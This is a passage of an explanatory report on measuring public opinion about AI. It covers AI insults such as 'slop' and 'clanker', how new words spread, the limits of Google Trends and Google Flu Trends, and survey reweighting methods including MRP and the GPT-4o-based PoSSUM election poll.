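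On 1 December 2026, Oxford University Press' *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026) announced the choice of an offshoot of "slop". "Slopaganda" means low-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI and spread online. Oxford reported that use of the word had risen more than 1,300% in a year, and coverage of the American midterm elections drove the increase, according to Inquisitr's *Oxford names 'slopaganda' its 2026 Word of the Year* (2026). The percentage doesn't show whether the word is common, because a rise from 1 use in every 100 million words to 14 would also be a 1,300% increase.

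Other word-of-the-year choices in 2026 also reflected the argument over AI. Cambridge Dictionary picked "human", citing concerns about AI, according to ABC News' *Cambridge Dictionary chooses 'human' as word of the year* (2026). Oxford University Press' *Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026) lists "doomerism", extreme pessimism about a threat such as AI or climate change, among the other candidates.

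Word-of-the-year lists are poor measures of opinion because people choose the winners. Merriam-Webster leaves the decision to its editors, and Oxford invited the public to vote on its shortlist. The lists show that editors considered a word characteristic of the year, which can happen because people who feel no hostility toward AI find the word useful. Li and Banks note that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named "managing AI slop" as a priority for 2026. YouTube offers its users AI video tools, so Mohan was using the critics' insult as the ordinary name for a business problem.

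### Measuring how a word spreads

Researchers start with a word's relative frequency, the number of times it appears divided by the total number of words in the collection. Dividing corrects for growth, since a platform that doubles in size will contain about twice as many uses of every word.

A word that catches on often follows an S-shaped path, which the logistic curve describes:

*f*(*t*) = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

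Here *f*(*t*) is the word's relative frequency at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling at which it levels off, *r* is the growth rate and e is a constant, about 2.718. At the midpoint, *t*₀, the frequency is half its ceiling and growing fastest. The curve assumes that people pick up a word from those who already use it, so growth is slow while the word has few users and slows again once most potential users have learned it.

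The early part of a word's growth curve gives almost no information about where its use will level off. Suppose two hypothetical words both grow at a rate of 1 per week. The first levels off at 20 uses per million words and reaches its midpoint in week 6, while the second levels off at 200 and reaches its midpoint a little after week 8. In week 4 they stand at about 2.4 and 2.7 uses per million, a gap that ordinary noise could hide, though the second word will end up ten times as common. Nobody counting "clanker" in its first few weeks could have told whether its use would level off low or high.

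The logistic curve also never comes down, so it can't describe a word that people drop. In *Making "fetch" happen*, Stewart and Eisenstein (2018) fitted a hump-shaped curve to words that rose and then fell.

A word's relative frequency can rise even if no new people use it. Suppose a forum has 100 members who each write 1,000 words a month. In June, 10 members use "clanker" twice each. In July, the same 10 use it eight times each, so its relative frequency quadruples.

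Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2010), in *Niche as a determinant of word fate in online groups*, devised a measure that exposes this. They divide the number of people who used a word by the number expected if everyone drew on the same vocabulary at random:

dissemination = actual users ÷ expected users

expected users = sum over all members of (1 − e^(−*f* × *m*))

In this formula, *f* is the word's relative frequency and *m* is the number of words a member wrote. A result of 1 means that the word is spread as evenly as expected by chance, and a result well below 1 means that a few people account for most of the uses. For the invented forum, *f* × *m* is 0.2 in June and 0.8 in July. The table also includes an alternative July in which 45 members use the word.

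| Invented month | Uses | Uses per million words | Actual users | Expected users | Dissemination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 20 | 200 | 10 | 18 | 0.55 |
| July, same members | 80 | 800 | 10 | 55 | 0.18 |
| July, more members | 80 | 800 | 45 | 55 | 0.82 |

A frequency chart would look the same for both versions of July. Altmann and colleagues found that the first version was the usual one in two discussion groups on Usenet, an early internet forum system. One group was about hip-hop and the other about the Linux operating system. When a word became more frequent, its dissemination generally fell, and the correlations between the two changes were −0.54 and −0.55. Most rises in frequency therefore came more from repetition by people already using the word, or from talk about a single topic, than from wider adoption.

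The same calculation works for communities. A word used in gardening and football forums has spread further than one used equally often but only in AI forums. A national total can also hide very uneven spread between places. *Diffusion of Lexical Change in Social Media* (2012) analysed 107 million tweets and found that American cities with similar demographics, especially racial make-up, were the most likely to influence each other's vocabulary.

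Another measure is the range of contexts in which a word appears. Stewart and Eisenstein counted the distinct three-word sequences containing each word, then compared the count with the number expected for a word of that frequency. If 1,000 people post the caption "when a clanker picks up", the word appears in only three sequences: "when a clanker", "a clanker picks" and "clanker picks up". A thousand people writing their own sentences could produce nearly 3,000. A count lower than expected suggests that people are copying a phrase, as they do when a meme spreads.

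### Which new words last?

Altmann and colleagues found that words concentrated among few users tended to decline over the next two years. A word with a dissemination (a measure of how widely it is spread among users) of 0.4 usually became less common, while one with a dissemination of 1 usually held steady or became more common. The result held for every pair of dates they compared in both groups, and dissemination predicted changes in a word's use far better than its frequency did.

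The number of people using a word mattered much less on Reddit. Stewart and Eisenstein followed 1,125 growing words and 533 that rose and fell, using 1.6 billion comments from June 2013 to May 2016. Words that appeared in a wide range of contexts were more likely to last. The estimated chance that a word was growing rather than declining was below 40% for the tenth of words with the narrowest range and nearly 70% for the tenth with the widest. The number of users had no significant link with how long a word survived. The researchers suggest this may be because Reddit is divided into thousands of forums, and a word popular in one may never reach the others.

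The range of contexts in which a word appeared explained only about 1.3% of the variation in how much a growing word's frequency changed over two years, compared with 21% for its frequency at the start. Most of the declining words had begun to fall within 12 months of the start of the data. "Clanker" had been a popular insult for a year by July 2026, so its appearance in a headline that October is mild evidence that it will last.

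These findings may not apply well to either word. Stewart and Eisenstein excluded any word that could plausibly appear in a newspaper, because outside events might drive its growth, and "clanker" and "slop" now appear in headlines. Altmann and colleagues did study some words of that kind, such as names of products and public figures. These often spread from a small number of users and kept growing anyway because of events outside the forum. For example, "Eminem" became more frequent in the hip-hop group in 2005, when the press reported that the rapper might retire. "Slopaganda" resembles these names, since election coverage drove its rise and its use may fall once the coverage ends.

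"Slop" will probably outlast "clanker". Linguists have proposed that being unobtrusive and giving rise to other forms are among the things that help a word last. "Slop" is an ordinary old word that has already produced "slopaganda", while "clanker" is conspicuous, and people often stop to argue about it.

### Arguments about the words themselves

*Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives* (Mütt, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu in Estonia, classifies AI pejoratives by target. Some insult the machines ("clanker"), some the output ("slop") and others the people who use AI ("prompstitute"). Enregisterment is the process by which words come to be associated with a particular kind of speaker or attitude. A later term, "meat proxy", also insults people who use AI. A software developer coined it for someone who forwards AI-written text or code without checking it, according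 to *Your Coworkers Are Becoming "Meat Proxies" for AI* (Tangermann, 2026).

Mütt analysed 20 English-language news and magazine articles, most of them about "clanker", and 177 items from 22 Reddit communities. People explicitly discussed the words in 118 of the Reddit items, and the other 59 were background material such as memes and ranked lists of insults. People most often disagreed about whether "clanker" is a slur. Many said it can't be, because machines have no feelings to hurt. Others replied that the machine's feelings don't matter, because jokes about "clankers" copy jokes that use racial slurs. Some worried about insulting AI systems that might one day deserve moral consideration, and one person asked whether using the word at work could lead to discipline.

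Mütt's central argument is that disputes over these words make them recognisable before people agree on what they mean. If so, a word can spread because people object to it. The thesis can't show how common the disputes are, because Mütt searched for phrases such as "AI slur" and selected items that discussed the words, dropping 49 that merely used them. Mütt acknowledges that the material is not representative. It shows that disputes over the words are a recognisable part of the talk in at least 22 communities, but their share of all uses is unknown.

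The news articles added to the confusion. Thirteen of the 20 headlines used "slur" for the word without qualification, but several of those articles then avoided the label in the journalist's own voice. Seventeen presented the word as a meme or cultural event and 14 explained it by social anxiety, mostly about jobs, so at least 11 did both. Mütt also found that people posted the headlines back to Reddit as jokes or as proof that they had been right, so each explanation of the word led to more mentions of it.

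### One count, several meanings

Suppose Dana, the receptionist in Ohio, spends twenty minutes on an insurer's automated phone system and posts that the clanker hung up on her. Her brother replies with a line from Star Wars that contains the word. A news site publishes an explainer headed "What is a clanker?", and a reader comments that the word sounds racist and people should stop using it. A program that searches for "clanker" would count all four posts, although only Dana's expresses hostility to a machine.

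The mixture of uses can also change from month to month. If people use the word 1,000 times in July and 3,000 times in August, and 600 uses in each month are angry, the count triples while the amount of anger stays the same. A burst of news coverage could cause this. Counts of "slop" also include references to pig feed and bad films. Li and Banks avoided that problem by searching only for "AI slop" and its variants, but they missed everyone who wrote "slop" alone.

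Li and Banks read 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, dated from January 2023 to October 2025. Many people complained about distorted bodies, nonsensical plots and videos of cruelty to animals. Others followed the absurd recurring characters for fun, or defended AI content they considered good by saying it wasn't slop. Li and Banks conclude that audiences contest what counts as slop, and they include this disagreement in their definition. A person who says "that isn't slop, it's well made" is defending AI content, but a program that counts uses of the word would still add the comment to its total.

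Counting uses of "clanker" can also understate hostility to AI. Some Reddit users in Mütt's study opposed AI but rejected the word because they thought language resembling slurs would discredit their criticism.

### Shared grievance or travelling joke?

Mütt argues that insults are useful when neutral language is slow to appear, because a single word can both describe a thing and condemn it. Before "slop", people annoyed by AI pictures in their feeds had to explain the annoyance, and afterwards one word was enough. On this reading, the popularity of the July 2025 post about customer service shows how many people recognised the experience. But people may simply have found the post funny, and its two hundred thousand likes are consistent with either explanation.

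Survey data give little support to the idea that "clanker" marked a change in general opinion. Axios reported the word's rise alongside Pew's figures on concern about AI, but the overall share of people who were concerned was flat from August 2023 to June 2026, so it can't explain why the word took off in July 2025 rather than a year earlier.

The match is better for adults under 30. In Pew's surveys, their concern rose by 8 points in the year before June 2025 and by another 8 in the year after. The word can't have caused the first rise, which happened before it took off. It may have given a younger audience a way to express a feeling that was already growing, although the users' ages are unknown. It is also unclear from the surveys whether the word then made young people more hostile. The margin of error is about 6 points on one year's change and about 10 points on the difference between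 two successive changes, so concern could have risen considerably faster in the second year without Pew detecting it.

The general surveys may also be the wrong comparison. The posts that Axios quoted were about phone calls, and someone can hate automated customer service while feeling equally concerned and excited about AI as a whole. A flat result from Pew therefore doesn't rule out a growing grievance about call centres. To test for one, a researcher would need responses to the same survey question about automated customer service from before and after July 2025.

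The case that "slop" reflects a shared grievance is stronger, but the grievance is narrower. People have used the word for AI output for several years and have built new words on it, and a platform's chief executive has acknowledged the problem it describes. The complaint is about what fills people's feeds, and many people who make it may have no objection to AI in medicine or to using a chatbot at work.

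### Data that would separate the two readings

Researchers would first have to label how each use of "clanker" is meant. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how communities and moderation software treat reclaimed slurs, provides a model. Its instructions for annotators distinguish a slur aimed at someone else from one in a quotation, a sarcastic remark, a memory of hearing it or a discussion of the word itself. Applying similar labels to a random sample of 500 uses of "clanker" each month would be fairly inexpensive. If 60% were hostile, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, before allowing for disagreements between annotators. That is precise enough to show whether hostile uses grew as fast as the total.

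Researchers would also need to count complaints that don't contain the word. If people who had long complained about "robots" on the phone switched to "clanker", the word would spread while the total number of complaints stayed level. If the grievance itself were spreading, the total should rise, and people and communities that had not complained before should start to. A meme should produce many copies of a few phrases, then fade within months. Fading alone would be weak evidence of a meme, though, because people can tire of a joke and still have the complaint.

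To link use of a word such as "clanker" directly to opinion about AI, a survey could ask a probability sample whether they had used the word, what they meant by it, and then one of the usual tracking questions on AI. If 5% of 5,000 respondents had used it, the margin of error on their answers would be 6 or 7 points, small enough to show whether they were much more hostile to AI than everyone else.

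## Do search trends measure opinion or only attention?

Searches are better evidence of what people are paying attention to than of what they think about it. In a few tested cases, they have followed what Americans considered the country's main problems, and one well-known study used them to estimate a prejudice that people may hide from pollsters. But Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate an official figure, did well for a few years and then became badly inaccurate, even though flu is much easier to define than AI.

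### How Google builds the index

Most of this research uses Google Trends, a free tool with data going back to 2004. The tool never gives the number of searches for a term. According to Google, it takes a sample of searches, drops repeated ones by the same person within a short time, and works out each term's share:

share = searches for the term ÷ all searches, in the same place and period

Google then divides each share by the largest one in the window that the user has chosen:

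index = 100 × share ÷ largest share in the window

An index of 50 therefore means that the term's share of searches was half its highest share in that window. The index doesn't show what fraction of the population searched for the term.

Search trend values are scaled to the highest point in the series, so one burst of news can shrink every earlier value. The table uses invented shares for the search "will AI take my job". In week 6, a large company announces that it is replacing staff with AI.

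| Week | Searches per million | Index, downloaded after week 5 | Index, downloaded after week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 67 | 13 |
| 2 | 22 | 73 | 15 |
| 3 | 25 | 83 | 17 |
| 4 | 24 | 80 | 16 |
| 5 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| 6 | 150 | – | 100 |
| 7 | 36 | – | 24 |

Both downloads are correct, but interest climbs to a peak in the first, while the same five weeks look almost flat in the second, even though the share of searches grew by half. A bigger spike would distort the trend more. If week 6 had reached 1,500 searches per million, the first five weeks would round to 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the 50% growth would look like a doubling.

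The index can also rise when nobody is searching for the term more often. Suppose people in a city make a million searches a week, 100 of them about AI and jobs. They then start asking a chatbot for recipes and travel tips instead of searching for them, so the total falls to 800,000, while searches about AI and jobs are still 100. Their share rises from 100 to 125 per million, and the index goes up by a quarter.

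Rare searches are also hard to measure. Google shows a 0 for any term below an undisclosed minimum volume, so a 0 can mean no searches or too few to report. To protect privacy, Google also adds random noise, which is most noticeable for rare terms, and it warns users not to treat one-off spikes in those terms as real searches.

Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons (2025), in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, point out that sampling also makes the index unstable. Requests for the same series on different days can return different numbers, and the versions sometimes move in opposite directions. This happens mostly with rare terms and small countries. Google publishes no margin of error. Hölzl and colleagues therefore advise researchers to download the same series on several days, average the results and report how much they varied, and to seriously reconsider using the data if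 the downloads differ widely.

### Which searches follow the public's concerns?

Even a stable index is useless if people search the term for reasons unrelated to the issue being studied. Mellon's *Making Inferences About Elections and Public Opinion Using Incidentally Collected Data* sets out three tests. A term has face validity if it looks like a plausible measure of an issue, as "council housing" does for concern about housing in Britain. It has content validity if most people who search it are looking for information about that issue. Google Trends lists the fuller searches behind a term, so a researcher can check whether people searching "jobs" want vacancies or a film about Steve Jobs, and exclude unrelated searches. A term has criterion validity if its index tracks a trusted measure of the same issue.

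Mellon (2014), in *Internet search data and issue salience*, compared weekly American searches with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. Searches followed the answers on fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism, and Mellon produced weekly measures of salience for these four issues from 2004 to 2010. Searches matched the answers less closely on other issues. According to Hölzl and colleagues, Mellon first checked the series for seasonal patterns and trends, which can produce accidental matches like those that misled some researchers who compared tweets with polls.

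Most search terms with face validity failed at least one of the other two tests. Only 5 of 20 series passed both in the United States, 5 of 12 in Spain and 14 of 39 in the United Kingdom, or about a third across the three countries. A researcher who chooses a term only because it looks sensible will therefore usually choose one that fails.

The four successful issues may all be ones that give people something to look up. A driver who has just paid more for petrol might search for a cheaper filling station and, if Gallup calls, name fuel prices as the biggest problem. Other issues can trouble people without giving them anything to look up. Whatever the reason, the searches match only salience. Gallup's question doesn't record which side a person takes, and neither does a search, since people who want more immigration and people who want less may both look up immigration law.

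Searches also follow the news. *Capturing Curiosity* (Ripberger, 2011) found that searches about health care, global warming and terrorism tracked the amount of coverage in the *New York Times*, a common measure of public attention. This is good evidence that searches measure attention, but it also means that searches may rise because news coverage has increased, even if people's views haven't changed.

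Most researchers don't test their search terms. Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social science studies that had used Google Trends. Only 35% checked whether their terms measured what they were meant to, and only 7% checked whether another download would give similar numbers. The share that checked validity fell from 44% in 2014 to 33% in 2021, and studies in peer-reviewed journals did no better than the rest. Only four studies dealt with every problem on the reviewers' list. The review covered studies up to December 2021, so all of them predate ChatGPT.

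### The case for reading attitudes from searches

Some researchers think searches can reveal more than attention, because people have no interviewer to impress when they type into a search box. *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2014) used this idea to estimate how many votes Barack Obama lost because of racial prejudice.

Stephens-Davidowitz measured the share of Google searches from 2004 to 2007 that included a common racial slur in each of 196 American media markets (areas that receive the same television stations). He left out later years so that dislike of Obama himself could not have caused the searches. About a quarter of them also included the word "jokes". He then compared Obama's share of the vote in 2008 with that of John Kerry, the white Democrat who ran in 2004. Obama did better than Kerry nationally, but worse in places where people searched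 for the slur more often. The search rate alone explained 24% of the variation between media markets. Stephens-Davidowitz concluded that prejudice had reduced Obama's share of the national vote by about 4 percentage points in both 2008 and 2012, 1.5 to 3 times the estimates from surveys.

The search rate agreed fairly well with a survey measure of prejudice. Across 45 places, it correlated at 0.6 with the share of white people who told the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, that they supported a law against interracial marriage. Some of the disagreement came from the survey's small samples. In Wyoming, for example, only eight white people had answered the question. The survey found less prejudice in states that voted more heavily for Kerry, but the search data did not. Stephens-Davidowitz suggests this is because Democrats were less willing to admit to prejudice.

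Many people type a word for unrelated reasons, but Stephens-Davidowitz argues that such searches do little harm if they are about equally common everywhere. The most common search containing "God" was for the video game *God of War*, yet the share of searches containing the word explained 65% of the variation between states in belief in God.

The New Republic's *How Many Votes Did Racism Cost Obama?* raised a different objection, that regional voting patterns older than Obama's candidacy could explain much of the result. Democrats had been losing ground in Appalachia for years, and Western states, where people searched for the slur least, tended to swing towards the party out of power. Kerry in 2004 and Michael Dukakis in 1988 also did worse in places with high search rates, although the pattern was steeper for Obama.

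Polls from February 2008 that matched possible candidates against each other partly answer this objection. In states with high search rates, Obama did worse among white voters than Hillary Clinton did against the same Republican, while a general drift away from Democrats should have hurt both. The link between the searches and prejudice therefore looks sound, but the 4-point estimate is less secure.

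Little of this success would carry over to tracking opinion on AI. Stephens-Davidowitz compared places using four years of combined searches, so brief bursts of news had little effect on the result. Tracking opinion requires comparing one month with another, and news affects searches much more than it affects attitudes. The method is also most useful where people hide what they think. About half of Americans readily tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited about AI, so searches can add little to what surveys show. Searches might help measure things people conceal, such as using a chatbot at work against an employer's rules. Searches for "clanker" would probably be a poor measure of hostility, because many people look up a new insult to find out what it means.

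### Google Flu Trends

Unlike opinion researchers, flu researchers had a new official figure every week. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the current percentage from searches.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they built it. They used one equation:

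logit(*P*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(*Q*) + error

Here *P* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches for a chosen set of terms, and *β*₀ and *β*₁ are constants fitted to past data. The logit of a share such as *P* is the natural logarithm of *P* ÷ (1 − *P*), and using it keeps the estimates between 0% and 100%.

To choose the terms, the researchers tested each of the 50 million most common searches in the United States separately against the CDC's flu figures for nine regions. They ranked the searches by how well they fitted, then added them one by one to see how many to keep. The top 45 together gave the most accurate estimates, and all of them concerned flu or related illnesses. Of the next 55, 19 had nothing to do with flu. One of these was "high school basketball", which fitted because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. Accuracy dropped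 sharply when the researchers added the 81st term, "oscar nominations".

Ginsberg and colleagues tested their search-based flu estimates on 42 later weeks of data that they had not used to fit their model, and the estimates correlated at 0.97 with the official figures. They also warned that healthy but frightened people might search for flu and push the estimates too high.

Google Flu Trends made its first serious error in spring 2009, when a new strain, H1N1, caused a pandemic outside the usual flu season. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that the model's correlation with official figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in its first wave, and that its estimates were too low throughout the pandemic. Nearly half the search volume in the model came from terms about complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia,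 and people searched for these less than expected given the amount of illness.

Google refitted the model that September using data from the first wave, so the new version's correlation of 0.95 with that wave is unsurprising. Its correlation of 0.99 in the second wave was better evidence, since most of that wave came after the refit.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the 2012–13 season it predicted more than double the CDC's figure for the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The CDC's figures from three weeks earlier were a better guide to current flu than Google's estimates.

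Lazer and colleagues attribute the failure partly to how Google chose the search terms. Google had 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 official flu readings to match them against, so many terms were likely to fit by chance. The researchers think the first version was partly detecting winter rather than flu, which would explain why it missed an outbreak that began in spring.

Lazer and colleagues also suspected Google's changes to its search engine. In 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting related searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who typed symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in illness. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the model's errors, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Lazer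 and colleagues thought alarming news coverage, which many people had blamed, couldn't be the whole cause, because the estimates stayed too high for two years and the model had held up during earlier flu scares.

### Why a later system did better

The errors could have been corrected by comparing the estimates with the CDC's reports, because an estimate that was too high one week was likely to be too high the next. When Lazer and colleagues made this correction, combining Google's estimates with the CDC's older figures, the average error was 0.232 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for the older figures alone and 0.486 for Google Flu Trends alone. The searches therefore added useful information.

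Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, later judged them less harshly. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports arrive, so officials at the time had only provisional ones. Kandula and Shaman found that Google's estimates had 2.5 times the mean squared error of the provisional figures, even excluding the 2012–13 season, when Google's were especially inaccurate. But correcting the estimates with recent official data cut their error by 44%, and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the provisional figures.

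*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, by Yang, Santillana and Kou, replaced Google's model with ARGO, which estimates the current week's flu level from past CDC figures and about 100 separate search terms. The table compares ARGO with other methods from March 2009 to July 2015. The error column shows each method's typical error (the root mean squared error) as a multiple of the error from the persistence baseline, which repeats the previous week's official figure.

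| Method | Error relative to persistence | Correlation with official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence baseline | 1.00 | 0.961 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.875 |
| Past official figures, weighted | 0.96 | 0.964 |
| Google Flu Trends plus past official figures | 0.91 | 0.967 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.986 |

The correlations alone would be misleading. Google Flu Trends reached a correlation of 0.875, but its error was more than twice that of a rule that uses no search data.

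ARGO did better mainly because it refits itself every week to the previous two years of data, while Google rarely updated its model. ARGO also gives each search term its own weight and drops the ones that add nothing, keeping 14 on average, whereas Google added its terms together. When H1N1 arrived in 2009, ARGO's first estimate was too low because flu is normally rare at that time of year. By the following week, it had shifted some weight from past figures to searches. Its estimated peak for the 2012–13 season was one week off, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends.

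Other studies support combining search data with past data but disagree about how much it helps. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, found that adding Google's estimates to past flu data cut the error by 16% to 53%. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* found limited benefits when the forecasting model was already good.

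### What does a search for "AI" mean?

Someone who searches for "symptoms of flu" is at least thinking about flu, but people search for "AI" for much more varied reasons. Suppose that 1,000 of every million searches mention AI, with 700 from people trying to use it, 150 from homework, 100 from curiosity and 50 from worry. If homework searches double when the school year starts, the total rises by 15%, whereas it rises by only 5% if worried searches double. An analyst could therefore easily mistake the start of term for a rise in worry.

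The term would therefore probably fail Mellon's content test. Using a Google Trends "topic", which also includes misspellings, translations and related terms, might avoid this problem. But Hölzl and colleagues advise against topics because Google doesn't disclose which searches they contain or whether the list has changed.

Narrower searches are more promising. *Using Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience for Hard-to-Survey Populations* reports that searches showed immigrants' anxiety about deportation rising when governments threatened stricter policies, such as Arizona's immigration law, Senate Bill 1070. Few people look up deportation unless it might affect them or someone they know. The table applies the same reasoning to AI, but its entries are guesses that a researcher would have to check against the fuller searches Google lists.

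| Search | Other reasons to type it | Survey question that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI jobs" | Looking for work at an AI company | None until the researcher removes job hunters |
| "will AI take my job" | Homework, journalism, idle curiosity | YouGov's on workers' fear of losing their jobs to machines |
| "AI layoffs" | News about one company | Pew's and Gallup's on AI and the number of jobs |
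| "data center" | Renting server space, technician vacancies | None until the researcher removes business searches |
| "data center" plus a town's name | Property developers, local reporters | Annenberg's on data centres in people's own area |

"Will AI take my job" looks like the best candidate for a national series. It expresses the worry directly, and enough people probably search for it to avoid zeros. But it would be hard to test against survey answers, because YouGov asks its question only twice a year. Five years would give 10 readings, and two unrelated series of that length have a correlation stronger than 0.63, positive or negative, one time in 20.

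People who search for a town's name and "data center" probably have a real interest in the local project, but there may be so few of them that the search index shows zeros or random noise. Comparing whole states over a year, as Stephens-Davidowitz did with prejudice, would solve the volume problem but require an opinion figure for each state. Annenberg's survey of about 1,300 adults averages about 26 people per state, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

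Gallup's question about the most important problem isn't a good benchmark either, unless AI becomes a common answer. In a sample of 1,000, the margin of error is nearly as large as a change from 1% to 2% of respondents naming AI.

Letting a computer pick the search terms that best match the survey results, as Google did with flu, would be worse. Pew has published six readings of concern about AI. If a researcher compared them with 50 million series of random numbers, about 3,700 would correlate above 0.99 by chance. ARGO's weekly refitting wouldn't help, because a two-year window would contain only two of Pew's surveys.

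Changes in Google's products could make these measures unreliable, as they did Google Flu Trends. Google changed how it collects the data behind the index on 1 January 2022, between Pew's first two surveys. It has since introduced AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer questions directly. Google filters out the searches that these features run internally, but the data still lack the searches that people no longer make. If the most enthusiastic chatbot users now take most of their questions to chatbots, the people who still use Google are probably warier of AI than its users were before, and their searches would make the public look more worried even if no one had changed their mind. The CDC's weekly flu figures exposed this sort of drift in Flu Trends, but a change in who searches about AI could go unnoticed for a year or more.

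## Can online data be corrected or combined with surveys to give a better estimate?

Researchers have corrected badly skewed online samples well enough to come close to election results. The two clearest successes, a 2012 poll on a games console and a 2024 analysis of X accounts, both used how people had voted in the previous election. Opinion about AI has no equivalent of a past vote, and Pew's yearly survey is too infrequent to show whether a correction works.

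### Reweighting

Suppose that 80% of the people who post about AI use it, and 25% of these users are negative about it. The other 20% don't use AI, and 70% of them are negative. The share of all posters who are negative is:

raw estimate = 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 70% = 34%

If only half of all adults use AI, this figure gives non-users too little weight. Post-stratification gives each group its true share of the population instead:

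reweighted estimate = 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 70% = 47.5%

With more groups, the formula is:

estimate = (*N*₁*y*₁ + *N*₂*y*₂ + …) ÷ (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + …)

Here *N* is the number of people in each group in the population, and *y* is the share of that group in the sample who hold the view.

The researcher has to know which group each poster belongs to, but few posts reveal whether the writer uses AI. The number of AI users in the population also changes quickly, so the researcher must regularly update it from a survey.

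The method also assumes that people who post think like people in the same group who don't. Dana, the receptionist in Ohio, uses a chatbot but hardly ever posts about AI, so the calculation estimates her opinion from users who do post. If 45% of the users who don't post are negative, and posters are a tiny part of the population, the true negative share is about 57.5%, 10 points above the reweighted estimate.

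Reweighting can even make an estimate worse. Suppose instead that users who post are typical of all users, but that non-users post mainly when they are angry, and only 45% of the non-users who don't post are negative. The true figure is then about 35%, and the raw estimate of 34% was nearly right. The posts would look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require a survey that includes people who don't post.

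The assumption fails whenever a person's opinion affects whether or where they post. Cerina and Duch, in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, note that people often choose a social media platform because of their politics. Dividing people into narrower groups helps, since people who share an age, income and party are more alike, but it leaves fewer posters in each group.

### The Xbox poll

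Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) addressed the problem of small groups in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*. They ran an opt-in poll on the Xbox gaming platform for the last 45 days of the 2012 American presidential campaign and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

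The researchers divided the electorate by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This gave 176,256 possible combinations, or cells, with an average of fewer than two respondents each, so they could not simply take the average answer in each cell. They used multilevel regression, which estimates the effect of each trait from everyone who has it. In simplified form:

logit(*p*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *v* + *a*(state) + *a*(age) + *a*(sex) + … + *a*(2008 vote)

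Here *p* is the chance that a person in the cell supports Obama, *v* is his share of the vote in that state at the previous election, and each *a* is the effect of one trait. The model assumes that the effects of the different states, for example, are scattered around zero. A state with few respondents therefore gets an effect near zero unless their answers are very different. The estimate for older Democratic women in Wyoming draws on what older people, women and Democrats said in all states.

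Wang and colleagues then weighted the cells by their share of the electorate, using 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. The combined method is called multilevel regression and post-stratification, or MRP. The day before the 2012 election, their estimate of Obama's support was within 0.6 points of the result, and the average error across the states was 2.5 points. They estimated his support among women aged 65 and over at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll, although the Xbox sample probably included few women of that age.

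The correction also helps to separate real changes of opinion from changes in who responds. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that events in the 2012 campaign changed who answered polls more than they changed how people meant to vote, so many of the large swings in the polls were not real. Posts about AI probably have the same problem, so a researcher would need to reweight each month's posts separately.

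But the Xbox poll was a survey in which respondents gave their voting intentions and described themselves, so the researchers did not have to guess either from posts. Party and past vote also predict the next vote very well, which leaves less room for Xbox players to differ from other people in the same cell. Party predicts opinion on AI less well. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans oppose new data centres in their area.

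### PoSSUM

Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, applied MRP to people who had not answered any questions. PoSSUM is a program that estimated how Americans would vote in the 2024 presidential election from their X accounts. It worked in five steps:

1. It searched X for posts from the previous seven days. It gave equal weight to posts naming the candidates and to posts on trending topics, which brought in people who seldom discuss politics.
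2. It dropped accounts with no stated location. OpenAI's GPT-4o then screened out organisations, automated accounts and people outside the United States.
3. GPT-4o guessed each remaining person's sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote. The program kept the person only if the sample still needed someone of that type.
4. The program downloaded more posts, up to 20 for people it had found through politics and 40 for the others. GPT-4o read them and chose the person's most likely 2024 vote, writing an explanation first. Cerina worded this request in four ways and took the most common answer.
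5. MRP turned the guesses into national and state estimates.

The last of PoSSUM's five polls used about 1,050 accounts, ended ten days before the election and picked the right winner in 50 of 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.). This is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have been right in 45. Biden had won the other six by less than 3 points each, and PoSSUM got all of them right except Nevada.

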